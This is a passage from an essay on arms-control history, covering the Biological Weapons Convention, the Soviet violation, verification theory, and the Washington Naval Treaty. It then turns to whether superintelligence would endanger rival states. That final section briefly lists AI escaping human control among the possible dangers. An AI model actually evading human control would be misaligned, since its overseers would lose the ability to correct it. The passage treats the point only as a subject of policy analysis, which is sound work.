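The weapons were dangerous even though their military value was doubtful. The interagency group wrote that nobody was known to have used them in modern times, but Japan had spread disease in China during the Second World War and killed large numbers of people. Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on these weapons, points out in *Biological warfare*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a mass scale. Generals had trouble finding a use for a weapon that acted slowly and unpredictably when they already had nuclear weapons.

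Nixon renounced only the first use of chemical weapons and kept a stockpile to deter other countries and retaliate if necessary, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*. His advisers thought the United States could do without biological weapons, but chemical weapons act quickly enough to matter in a battle, and American intelligence credited the Soviet Union with a strong ability to use them in Europe.

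In *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, Mauroni (2014) disagrees that nuclear weapons made chemical and biological weapons unnecessary. He argues that these weapons provided a step between conventional and nuclear war, and that each superpower needed its own to deter the other from using them. This argument is reasonable for chemical weapons but weaker for biological ones, because a president who had to respond within hours could not have relied on a disease that took days to appear.

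### A cheap weapon that others could copy

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, thought an American program was harmful even if the weapons worked. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls visiting the Army's biological weapons center at Fort Detrick, Maryland, in 1963. A colonel told him the weapons would be cheaper than nuclear ones. Meselson concluded that their low cost was the best reason not to develop them. Because the United States could afford nuclear weapons when most countries couldn't, its interest was "to keep strategic weapons so expensive that nobody could afford them but us". He later took this argument to Kissinger, a friend from Harvard.

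Others in government had held similar views. A draft policy from the Johnson administration, in the State Department's records, was based on the premise that the spread of these weapons to new countries would harm the United States. It proposed ways to reduce the risk that American actions would encourage other countries to acquire them. The interagency group noted in 1969 that even a state with little modern industry could build crude weapons cheaply, partly because much of the technology was already public. Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan, in their 2009 study of Nixon's decision, also list concern about poorer states as one of the reasons for it.

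An American biological weapons program could make the weapons more attractive to other countries by showing that a great power valued them, and its discoveries might leak. Its advances might therefore help countries that otherwise had no weapon of mass destruction. That could make the United States less secure even if its main rival did nothing, which was not true for the first state to build in the earlier arms races.

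Changing the numbers in the simple game makes the difference clear. Suppose American security scores 3 when neither superpower has biological weapons. An American arsenal adds only 0.1, because nuclear weapons already deter attack, but it leads one more hostile country to build its own, which lowers the score by 0.5. Building therefore takes the American score from 3 to 2.6. If the Soviet Union builds anyway, the score is 2.5 if the United States holds back and 2.1 if it builds too. Holding back is better in both cases, unlike in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where building always is. The United States therefore did not need a Soviet promise before it stopped.

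This conclusion depends heavily on whether other governments would follow the American example. If they would make the same choices regardless, the loss of 0.5 disappears and the arsenal is worth keeping for its small benefit, unless the political harm outweighs it. Tucker calls the renunciation a misleading message to other countries that the weapons had little military use. If he is right, the government was trying to influence their choices by publicly giving up the weapons.

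Politics also influenced the decision. According to *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001), the administration wanted to answer its critics and get favorable publicity. Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved this. In public, Nixon said his decisions would "sharply reduce the chance" that any nation would ever use chemical or biological weapons.

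The announcement left open the question of toxins, which are poisons that living things produce and chemists can sometimes make. The Joint Chiefs wanted to class them as chemical weapons, and Kissinger suggested banning only those that came from living organisms. Meselson advised renouncing all toxins, and Nixon did so in February 1970. Kissinger later told Meselson that Nixon had cared only about a passage on his own credibility, which quoted a newspaper's question about how he could renounce nerve gas and then accept botulism.

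### What the convention prohibits

Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969. The American interagency group warned that the United States would have no way to verify it, since satellites and other outside means could not detect violations, and that accepting it would make other unverifiable treaties harder to refuse. But the group also pointed out that if the United States was going to give up the weapons anyway, a treaty would not make the country less safe and might restrain someone else. This was a sound argument for signing, but it assumed that nobody would become less vigilant because of the treaty.

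The Soviet Union at first insisted on banning chemical and biological weapons together, then agreed in 1971 to deal with biological weapons separately. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on April 10, 1972, and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins, whatever their origin, except in types and quantities that they can justify "for prophylactic [disease-preventing], protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention also prohibits weapons and equipment for delivering such agents in war, and required members to destroy or convert what they had within nine months. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already prohibited the use of biological weapons.

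The exemption is necessary, because a country can't make vaccines or study diseases without handling dangerous organisms. But it makes the legality of much biological work depend on its purpose, which outsiders can't see. A laboratory may do the same experiment to design a vaccine or a weapon, much as the same computer chips can train AI for civilian or military use. The INF Treaty, by contrast, banned the missiles it covered whatever their owners intended. Defensive research is especially hard to judge. Nixon's order, for example, allowed work on offensive uses where it was needed to plan defenses.

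The convention does not provide for inspectors. Members that suspect a violation can consult each other or complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France can each veto an investigation.

### The Soviet program

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Around the time it signed the convention, its leaders decided to expand the work and use advances in genetics. Much of the new program belonged to Biopreparat, an organization founded in the early 1970s that looked like a civilian drug enterprise and did make medical products. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and estimated that the whole Soviet program employed about 60,000 people at its height, which would make it by far the largest biological weapons program in history.

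In April 1979 an accident at a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, released anthrax into the air and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists, including Meselson, found this plausible. He changed his mind after leading a team to Sverdlovsk in 1992. The team mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip running downwind from the plant, and that animals had died farther along the same line. They published their findings in *Science* in 1994.

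Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, was the first insider to reveal much about the program. He defected to Britain in 1989, when the Soviet Union had been violating the convention for 14 years. Sverdlovsk had aroused suspicion after four years but had not given Washington proof. In the detection-lag example, restraint could survive a lag of at most six years if each period is a year.

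President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the offensive program had continued after the convention took effect. That May he told a Russian newspaper that military work had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, which happened while he was the region's Communist Party leader. He ordered an end to the program, and in September Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to each other's sites. Americans and Britons saw several civilian institutes, but Russia never let them into its main military laboratories, and the visits stopped in the mid-1990s. Russian officials have since gone back to denying that the country ever had an offensive program.

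### Why the Soviets cheated

Some Soviet officials said they believed the Americans were cheating too, and they had some grounds for suspicion. In 1975 a Senate investigation found that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in defiance of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations were probably an important motive for the Soviet program. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, has also written that American intelligence used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of a secret biological weapons program, which, if true, means the United States undermined its own renunciation.

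The CIA's stock cannot explain why the expansion began, since the Soviet leaders had approved it before the Senate's investigation. The false reports fit the dates better, but there is little evidence that they changed the leaders' decisions. Alibek's experience also suggests that the belief in an American offensive program was partly an excuse. In December 1991 he visited American sites with a Soviet team and saw no sign of such a program. By his account, his superiors wanted a report claiming the opposite.

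Soviet scientists and the armed forces each had their own reasons to want the program. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics for years, and leading biologists could win money for modern research by promising the military new weapons. The armed forces had an existing program to protect. Because nobody would inspect their laboratories, both groups could expect to escape notice. These motives explain the program's size better than fear of the United States does, although fear probably made it easier to justify.

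The lack of inspections contributed to both the cheating and the fear, because the Soviets could violate the treaty with little risk of being caught and the Americans could not prove that they had stopped. The Soviets also had little to lose if they were caught. The usual punishment for cheating is that the rival starts building again, but Washington thought biological weapons were useless to it whatever Moscow did, so it had no reason to resume its own program.

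Meselson still thinks a treaty without verification is useful. He repeats a former Soviet arms negotiator's argument that governments usually decide in committee whether to develop banned weapons, and that a treaty gives someone from the foreign ministry a reason to ask what will happen if other countries find out. That may have stopped some governments, but it did not stop the Soviet Union.

### What the violation cost

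Soviet cheating probably did little harm to American security during the Cold War. The Soviet Union could already destroy the United States with nuclear weapons, and the United States could respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons if it knew who was responsible. If it did not know, an American biological arsenal would not have helped either. The weapons also gave Moscow little leverage, because it could not threaten anyone with a program it denied having. The only people known to have died from the 1979 release were Soviet citizens.

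But the risks were larger than that record suggests. American defenses were preparing for a much weaker threat than the real one, and a worse accident could have started an epidemic. When the Soviet Union collapsed, thousands of weapons scientists lost their pay, and the United States paid for years to keep them and their collections of dangerous organisms away from other buyers. Even so, an American program would have prevented none of these dangers and might have added to them.

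The ban has held better elsewhere, though not perfectly. Nearly 190 countries have joined, and no government is confirmed to have used biological weapons on a large scale since 1975. Iraq, which had signed but not ratified the convention, built biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them. South Africa, a full member, had a secret program in the 1980s. In recent years the US State Department has accused Russia and North Korea of having offensive programs, which both deny, and has raised doubts about China and Iran.

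It is hard to know how much Nixon's example contributed. Chemical weapons, which the United States kept until after the Cold War, spread more widely, and Iraq used them repeatedly in the 1980s. This fits Meselson's argument, but chemical weapons are more useful in battle and would probably have spread further anyway. Meselson calls it almost hopeless to predict which governments will decide to build biological weapons. He thinks the decision is the main barrier, since crude weapons are not especially hard to make.

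### Why the inspection talks collapsed

The Soviet violation persuaded many governments that the convention needed inspectors. Members began negotiating a protocol in 1995, and by 2001 they had a draft that would have required countries to declare relevant sites, accept visits to them and allow investigations of suspected violations. The George W. Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001 and proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate that December, and the talks never resumed.

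The administration doubted that the protocol could catch cheaters, and it worried about exposing American biodefense research and companies' secrets, as Wampler recounts. The first objection is the strongest. Suppose that 1,000 laboratories and factories could support a weapons program and five of them do. Suppose also that inspections raise an alarm at 90 percent of the guilty sites and at 5 percent of the innocent ones, because innocent work can look suspicious. Inspectors would then expect about 4.5 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so about one alarm in 12 would be real. If inspections raised alarms at 1 percent of innocent sites instead, nearly one in three would be real. A government that was cheating could still plausibly claim that the alarm was false.

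Inspections can still be useful even if they don't prove guilt. A guilty government would have to hide its work from inspectors, keep more people quiet, and risk having to turn inspectors away without explanation. The Soviet government would have found it much harder to blame the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk on bad meat if foreign doctors and inspectors had been able to visit that year.

Meselson, who served on the American delegation at one of the meetings, blames the drug industry's trade association for the failure. He says the association assumed, without asking its members' chief executives, that factory visits would hurt the companies. After the United States had left the talks, Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told Meselson that Merck would have welcomed inspectors because its valuable secrets were in its research laboratories rather than on its production lines.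 Meselson's account may explain the industry's opposition, but it leaves out the administration's other objections, and much weapons work would take place in research laboratories, where Vagelos said Merck's secrets were.

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, had an easier task. Chemical companies wanted to improve their reputation, and two of them lent experts to help design inspections. A military chemical arsenal is also harder to hide than a biological one because it requires much more material. The 1969 review had noted that a small amount of a biological agent could cover hundreds of square miles. The organization that enforces the chemical treaty now employs several hundred people, while the biological treaty has only a handful of permanent staff.

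American biodefense was a sensitive subject for good reason. In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed secret projects that some experts thought violated the convention or came close to doing so. Later that year someone mailed anthrax to journalists and senators, killing five people. The FBI concluded in 2008 that the sender was a scientist at the Army's defensive laboratory at Fort Detrick, although some experts doubt that it proved its case. Inspections might have reassured other countries about such laboratories, but American officials feared that they would also expose weaknesses in the country's defenses.

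### A proposal to use AI

Members of the convention exchange information about their laboratories each year, but many do not take part and nobody checks what the others report. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological programs in Ukraine and made the first formal complaint to the Security Council under the convention. The United States said the laboratories did public health work. Russia and China voted for an investigation, while the United States, Britain and France voted against it and the other ten council members abstained.

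That December the convention's members set up a working group on ways to strengthen it, including verification. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not reach agreement in time.

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025, President Donald Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain what information the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it detected a possible violation. Countries have not agreed on such a system, and the convention still has no inspectors.

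AI could help analysts compare countries' declarations with scientific papers, purchases and satellite images, and pick out sites that deserve a closer look. If it made fewer mistakes than people do, it would raise fewer false alarms. But inspectors would still have to visit those sites, and governments would have to agree to let them in. A secret laboratory that publishes nothing and buys its supplies through an ordinary drug company, as Biopreparat could, might leave little for the software to find. Rival governments would also have to trust the data and the people who built the system, and the United States would be asking for that trust after rejecting the inspections that others had spent six years negotiating.

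## Why restraint held in some cases and failed in others

The six cases differ in what the rivals gave up, how they checked on each other and how long the arrangement lasted. Missile defense appears twice in the table because the end of the ABM Treaty changed the situation.

| Case | What states gave up | Before or after deployment | How they checked | States that mattered | How long it lasted | What ended it |
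|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hydrogen bomb** | Nothing. Nobody offered the test ban | It would have come before | Outside detection of tests | Two | No restraint | The American test of 1952 |
| **MIRVs** | Nothing jointly. The United States gave up its land-based MIRVs | After | Outside tracking of test flights, later inspectors | Two, now three or more | The American step has lasted since 2014 | The United States may now reverse it |
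| **Missile defense, 1972 to 2002** | Nationwide defenses | Mostly before | Satellites and other national technical means | Two | 30 years | American withdrawal |
| **Missile defense since 2002** | Nothing | After | No agreed checks | At least four, counting North Korea | No agreement, though defenses stayed small | Golden Dome may end this |
| **Intermediate-range missiles** | All land-based missiles of this class | After | Inspectors for 13 years, and satellites throughout | Two, later China as well | 31 years | A Russian violation and American withdrawal |
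| **Biological weapons** | All of them | After | No inspections | Many | In force since 1975 | Still in force, though the Soviet Union never complied |

Governments found it no easier to give up a weapon before they had it than after. The superpowers could have forgone the hydrogen bomb and the MIRV when neither side had anything to dismantle, but they built both. Under the INF Treaty, they later destroyed 2,692 missiles, many of them nearly new.

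The ABM and INF treaties each lasted about 30 years, and both began as agreements between two countries. By the time each treaty ended, American officials also worried about a country outside it, North Korea for the ABM Treaty and China for the INF Treaty. The largest violation by far was of the biological weapons treaty, which had no inspections.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Rivals in an arms race often spend heavily to reach a balance of power that they could have agreed on for less. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that governments seldom make such agreements because inspections that would expose cheating can also reveal information useful in a war, such as where a base is weak. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, is not enough on its own, because a state could prove its honesty by letting its rival look everywhere. An agreement needs inspections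 that reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the rival would rather exploit the information than keep the bargain.

Their model shows how much inspection it takes to deter cheating. Suppose that in each period a state can spend *k* on a secret attempt to build the weapon, which succeeds with probability *s*. If the attempt fails, the rival notices it with probability *t*. Compared with what the state would get if the deal collapsed, having the weapon is worth *G* more and keeping the deal is worth *R* more. Leaving out the discount on future periods, the state will keep its promise if

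[*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)]*R* ≥ *sG* − *k*.

If *R* is 2, *G* is 10, *k* is 0.1 and *s* is 0.1, the rival needs at least a 39 percent chance of noticing each attempt. If the weapon is more decisive, with *G* at 15, the rival needs at least a 67 percent chance. If *G* stays at 10 but the weapon takes twice as long to build on average, so that *s* is 0.05, a 16 percent chance is enough.

Coe and Vaynman also show that if perfect inspections revealed any cheating and nothing else, the two states could always find a deal, however tempting the weapon. A state that cheated would get no head start, so its rival would be no worse off than without an agreement. This holds only if the rival can still respond as quickly as before, which a government could not do if it had let its own laboratories run down under the treaty.

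Iraq in the 1990s is a clear example of a government that could not safely accept inspections. It had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing international inspectors. The worst disputes were over Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that both concealed the weapons programs and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

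The superpowers faced the same problem in the INF talks. American officials first proposed letting inspectors go almost anywhere at any time, then realized that this would also let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. In 1986 they turned to a narrower plan to monitor a single production site, using a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence more than real military secrets.

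This theory explains several of the six cases well. Satellites could monitor the large radars that a nationwide missile defense needed, so the ABM Treaty did not need inspectors. Biological weapons were so easy to hide that a treaty without inspectors could not stop the Soviet Union from making them. In 2001 the United States rejected inspections partly to protect its biodefense research.

But the theory doesn't easily explain the hydrogen bomb or MIRVs. American scientists expected to detect Soviet hydrogen bomb tests from abroad, and each superpower could track the other's missile flights. If checking had been the main obstacle, bans on these weapons should have been among the easiest to agree on. The INF case is also less clear than it looks. Soviet factories held much the same secrets in 1987 as in 1983, but Gorbachev wanted a treaty and may have decided that protecting those secrets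 mattered less.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that better sensors, more open societies or a neutral inspectorate could make agreements easier. An inspectorate would have to report any cheating and keep everything else secret. The CIA's reported use of the inspection teams in Iraq gave governments good reason to doubt that an inspectorate could do both.

### Weapons that resemble civilian technology

A ban tends to need more inspection when the weapon closely resembles something civilians use. Inspectors would also learn more about matters outside the ban if the armed forces and industry use the same technology widely.

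Nuclear fuel presents only the first problem. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and only someone inside can tell which it is doing. But such plants are largely separate from the rest of the armed forces and the economy, so an inspector there learns little about tanks or aircraft. Most countries have accepted such inspections under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968, which prohibits all members except the five that already had nuclear weapons from acquiring them.

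A technology can also become easier to limit as military and civilian designs diverge. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted inspectors at space launch sites too, because the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for both purposes. The Soviets refused. By the early 1970s their missiles stood in underground silos that looked nothing like space launch sites, and the SALT negotiators could do without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to better satellites, but the satellites improved at about the same time as the designs diverged, and both changes must have helped.

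Weapons in space became harder to restrict over time. In 1967 few satellites existed, each did a narrow job, and the superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s spacecraft could approach and repair a satellite, so they could also wreck one. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused. In a 1984 report, the Reagan administration said that inspecting space systems might disclose too much about American military and civilian programs. Repeated talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, and the interceptors planned for Golden Dome would raise the same problem.

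Biological weapons are hard to ban because a vaccine plant can look like a weapons plant and biotechnology is part of many industries. Hydrogen bomb tests and MIRV test flights are much easier to recognize. This difference helps explain which bans governments could have checked, but not why they rejected some of the bans they could have checked.

### What each side hoped to gain

An agreement also needs enough support inside each government. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three aims, each based on a different view of what causes wars. People who blame arms industries and militarism want disarmament, those who blame particular weapons want stability, and those who blame aggressive governments want an advantage over them.

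The American position on the ABM Treaty was a compromise between those who wanted stability and those who wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban missile defenses permanently. A ban that also covered testing would have been easier to verify, but the Pentagon insisted on keeping its test ranges so that it could build a better system later. The Pentagon's allies also insisted on the withdrawal clause, which Soviet negotiators and American supporters of stability thought unnecessary. In 1971 the Pentagon had tried to get four American missile defense sites for each Soviet one.

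Supporters of disarmament joined the coalition behind the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in the 1980s because they thought deep cuts in missiles would be possible only if both countries remained vulnerable. But by the late 1990s, many of those who wanted an advantage believed missile defense technology was ready. They no longer had a reason to support the treaty, and President George W. Bush used its withdrawal clause to leave.

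Advantage also helps explain why the MIRV talks failed. Stopping in 1970 would have deprived the United States of its lead and left the Soviet Union behind. Coe and Vaynman object that a government that wants superiority should still prefer to get it cheaply, through a treaty. That is true in principle, but the Soviets would have had to give up their chance of equality, which they expected to reach within a few years. The hydrogen bomb is harder to explain this way. In 1952 the State Department's consultants thought a test ban would favor the United States, but the government tested the bomb anyway.

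In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) argues that the two superpowers used arms control both for stability and to contain challenges to their joint dominance, which they feared could lead to war between them. This second motive weakens when a third country becomes too strong for the other two to manage. Three rivals also have three relationships to balance instead of one, so a limit that reassures two of them may leave the third feeling exposed.

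### The Washington Naval Treaty

These explanations can be checked against an agreement from before the nuclear age, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit the size, guns and total tonnage of their large warships. Japan accepted six tons of battleships for every ten that the United States or Britain could have. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage close to home.

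The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident that it would soon hear from some source if anyone started a new one. The treaty and a second one, signed in London in 1930, held back competition in large warships until the mid-1930s. Governments spent less on these ships but kept buying other weapons.

The same countries also discussed limits on armies and aircraft but could not agree. Factories that made civilian airplanes could quickly switch to making bombers, and conscription could enlarge an army with little warning. France wanted inspectors, and the Allies had already shown in defeated Germany that intrusive inspection could work. But British officials feared that inspectors would discover how small Britain's military stocks were, which the head of the Admiralty called "the bareness of the cupboard". If they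 had, France might have doubted Britain's promise to help defend it against Germany.

This comparison supports two of the explanations. Governments limited the weapon they could count from outside and failed to limit the ones that required inspectors. The treaty also gave Japan and the United States different advantages. But after Japan's government changed its aims, it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan had also cheated, and spies could not easily detect small excesses in a ship's tonnage.

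### Possible only when nobody needs it

Colin Gray, a strategist who advised the Reagan administration, thought this pattern was general. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that arms control must fail because, in Bauer's summary, countries can get it only when they no longer need it. The more two governments expect to fight, the less willing they are to give up weapons that matter. When relations improve, they want fewer weapons anyway, so the treaty gets credit for a change that the better relations had already caused.

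In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) extends this argument to a century of treaties. She says the United States follows agreements to the letter while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. In the foreword, Keith Payne, who co-founded the institute that published the study, says Washington often avoids confronting violations to protect the negotiating process. He and Dodge want a team of skeptics inside the government to challenge its assumptions before it signs a treaty.

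Much of the record supports them. The Soviet Union secretly kept its biological weapons and built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, and Russia tested a forbidden cruise missile. The INF Treaty came as the Cold War was easing. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them after it invaded Ukraine. But the United States did not always follow treaties to the letter either. The Reagan administration reinterpreted the ABM Treaty to allow tests that the American negotiators had meant to prohibit.

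Gray's argument explains when governments sign treaties better than it explains whether the treaties matter. The test ban of 1963 came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. The ABM Treaty lasted through the early 1980s, when superpower relations were as bad as at any time since that crisis, although his argument implies that it should have collapsed. The treaty also had some effect, because the Reagan administration would hardly have needed to reinterpret a treaty that did not restrict it.

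The paradox also becomes impossible to refute if every failed agreement counts as proof that arms control is impossible and every successful one as proof that it was unnecessary. Supporters of arms control have a similar problem. *Why Arms Control?* (Wolfsthal, 2020) claims that verified agreements arguably kept the arms race from getting worse, but nobody can directly observe what would have happened without them.

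### Whether one side can win an arms race

The case for mutual restraint assumes that both sides lose an arms race. In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green argues that American leaders often doubted this during the Cold War. They thought they could gain by steering the competition toward accuracy, sensors and other technologies in which the United States was ahead. In a 2015 article, Austin Long and Green argue that American intelligence had become much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts believed. If so, Soviet second-strike forces were less secure than they looked.

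Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that nuclear weapons are now harder to protect, because more accurate weapons threaten hardened silos, and harder to hide, because remote sensing has improved. They conclude that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent". They want the United States to improve its ability to destroy enemy nuclear forces and to avoid cutting its own arsenal.

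Lieber and Press are skeptics of mutual vulnerability, but unlike some other skeptics, they accept in a *Strategic Studies Quarterly* article that a stalemate existed in the later decades of the Cold War. Their view fits the judgment that MIRVs never gave either superpower a plausible way to win a nuclear war. Their case for competing therefore depends mainly on newer technology.

A country that wants to disarm its rival has to destroy almost all of the rival's weapons. Suppose the rival has 200 missile launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, two launchers survive on average, and the attacker has only about a 13 percent chance of destroying all 200. Supporters of counterforce would reply that losing two cities is far better than losing 200. That is a serious argument if war is coming anyway, but a weak reason to take bigger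 risks in a crisis.

Fetter and Glaser (2005) make a similar distinction in *Counterforce Revisited*. They accept that under narrow conditions, planning to limit the damage a small nuclear force could do might be worth the dangers. But they warn that relying on this ability to support a more assertive foreign policy would needlessly increase the chance of nuclear war. The rival can also respond by building more missiles, hiding them better or preparing to launch on warning, which may remove the advantage without removing the added danger.

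The best historical evidence that one side can win an arms race is economic and diplomatic. The Cold War race strained the Soviet economy far more than the American one, and the Soviet Union gave up more in the INF Treaty. By 1991 the United States may well have been more secure than it would have been if both countries had held back in the 1970s. But American leaders could not have known in 1983 that the next few years would bring Gorbachev instead of a war, so the buildup may have been a bad gamble even if it left the country safer.

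Even when one side would win a race, an agreement can benefit both. In the simple game described earlier, each state scores 3 if both hold back. If the stronger state would score 3.5 and the weaker one 1 when both build the weapon, the stronger state has no reason to accept equal restraint. But the race lowers their combined score from 6 to 4.5. If both hold back and the weaker state makes a concession worth 1 point, the stronger gets 4 and the weaker gets 2, so both do better than they would by racing.

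The unequal battleship ratio of 1922 was partly a bargain of this kind, since the United States could have outbuilt Japan. A weaker government will accept such a bargain only while it believes it would lose the race, and the terms can look humiliating to its successors. The Soviet Union had no reason to accept one on MIRVs, because it rightly expected to catch up.

### What six cases cannot prove

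Most of these cases involve the same two countries, and the cases affected one another. Russia abandoned START II because the United States left the ABM Treaty, for example, so the two failures are not independent evidence. With so few cases, several of the many possible explanations fit the record about equally well. Historians also judge how worried a government was about inspections partly from what it said while refusing them, so it is hard to tell whether the worry was the reason for the refusal or an excuse.

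The choice of weapons also affects the comparison, because it includes only those that strategists have claimed left both sides less safe. Missile submarines probably made both superpowers safer, and hardly anyone regrets that neither side gave them up. A list chosen at random would include more weapons like submarines, and might also include cases in which two governments separately decided not to build a weapon and left few records of why.

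A more serious problem is that governments may give up only the weapons they do not want. Nixon's advisers thought biological weapons were nearly useless to the United States, and the missile defenses of 1972 barely worked. The superpowers went ahead with hydrogen bombs and MIRVs, which they valued much more. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons and kept them in violation of the treaty banning them. Verification and the number of rivals may therefore matter less than they appear to in the table.

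Two agreements are partial exceptions. The Soviet Union gave up its modern SS-20s in the INF Treaty, but it could still reach the same targets with intercontinental missiles. The Washington treaty of 1922 limited the number of battleships, which every major navy valued, but did not abolish them. In these cases, no two rivals gave up a weapon that both badly wanted and neither yet had.

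## Whether advanced AI would make rival states less safe

Superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, does not exist yet. The United States and China could still forgo it without dismantling anything, as the superpowers could have forgone the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Whether that would make both countries safer depends on the dangers AI would create. AI might expose the weapons each country relies on for retaliation, leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, tempt the country that is behind to attack while it still can, or escape human control. The evidence is better for some of these dangers than for others, and AI well short of superintelligence could cause the first two.

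### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an essay in AI Frontiers, argues that disarming a nuclear rival is nearly impossible today, partly because no attacker knows where all the rival's submarines and launchers are. The attacker would have to do several things at nearly the same time: track every missile submarine and destroy them all within minutes, find the truck-mounted missiles, hit every silo almost directly, and shoot down whatever the rival still launched.

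AI might change that by picking out faint signals from more satellite images and sonar recordings than human analysts could study. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn of a "transparent ocean" that would leave submarines nowhere to hide. Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI center, makes a more limited claim in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. He writes that a government might lose confidence in its ability to retaliate if an adversary's AI could reliably locate submarines.

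The political scientist James Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks about as well as people, would not make a disarming strike reliable or a missile shield perfect. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he writes that the defender can use decoys, move its weapons at random, cut its command systems off from outside networks and find other ways to deliver warheads, and that the attacker can never rehearse the whole operation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* lists ways around a missile shield, including torpedoes, stealth bombers and bombs smuggled in beforehand, but points out that a shield has to stop only the missiles that survive the first strike.

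Suppose a country keeps eight submarines at sea with 64 warheads each, and an attacker has a 90 percent chance of sinking each one before it fires. If the results are independent, the attacker has only a 43 percent chance of sinking all eight. On average 51 warheads survive, and a missile defense that stops 80 percent of them lets about ten through. In practice the results would be correlated, because a method that finds one submarine will probably find the others, and a countermeasure that hides one may hide them all. The attacker would be risking its cities on a single method that it had never tried in war.

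Fearon has the better case for the AI of the next few years. He can't rule out what a superintelligence might invent, but nobody can test claims about that. His argument is less comforting in a crisis, because a government that merely suspects its submarines can be found may prepare to launch on warning. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organization, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are right.

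Better detection would hurt some states more than others. Russia and China have mobile land-based missiles and the United States has none, but the United States keeps most of its missile warheads on submarines. If American researchers found a reliable way to locate submarines underwater and rivals copied it, the United States could end up less secure than before, as it did with MIRVs.

### Less time to think

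AI can change a decision about nuclear war without the authority to launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* expects the American military to adopt AI first in early warning sensors and in tools that advise commanders. Better detection could strengthen deterrence. But officers may defer too readily to AI (automation bias), models sometimes make up information, and an enemy could exploit flaws in the software.

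Automation bias can cancel out a large gain in accuracy. Suppose an old warning system raises one false alarm a year, and its officers believe one false alarm in 100. A new system raises only one every ten years, but officers believe one in five because the system is rarely wrong. The yearly chance that officers believe a false alarm then rises from 1 percent to 2 percent. Stanislav Petrov dismissed the Soviet false alarm of 1983 partly because he did not trust the new satellites.

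Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI makes military strength harder to judge. AI can't be counted like missiles, and tests of its capabilities are imprecise. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. Both could then expect to win. Several governments have given assurances that humans will keep control of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this, especially one falling behind. The Soviet Union's partly automated Perimeter system is a precedent for giving up some of that control.

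They also acknowledge that AI might make decisions more rational, since it lacks some of the emotions and mental shortcuts that mislead people. Nobody knows which effect would be larger. Much of this danger comes from how armed forces use AI, so governments could reduce it by keeping AI out of certain systems, without having to stop AI development.

### The temptation to attack first

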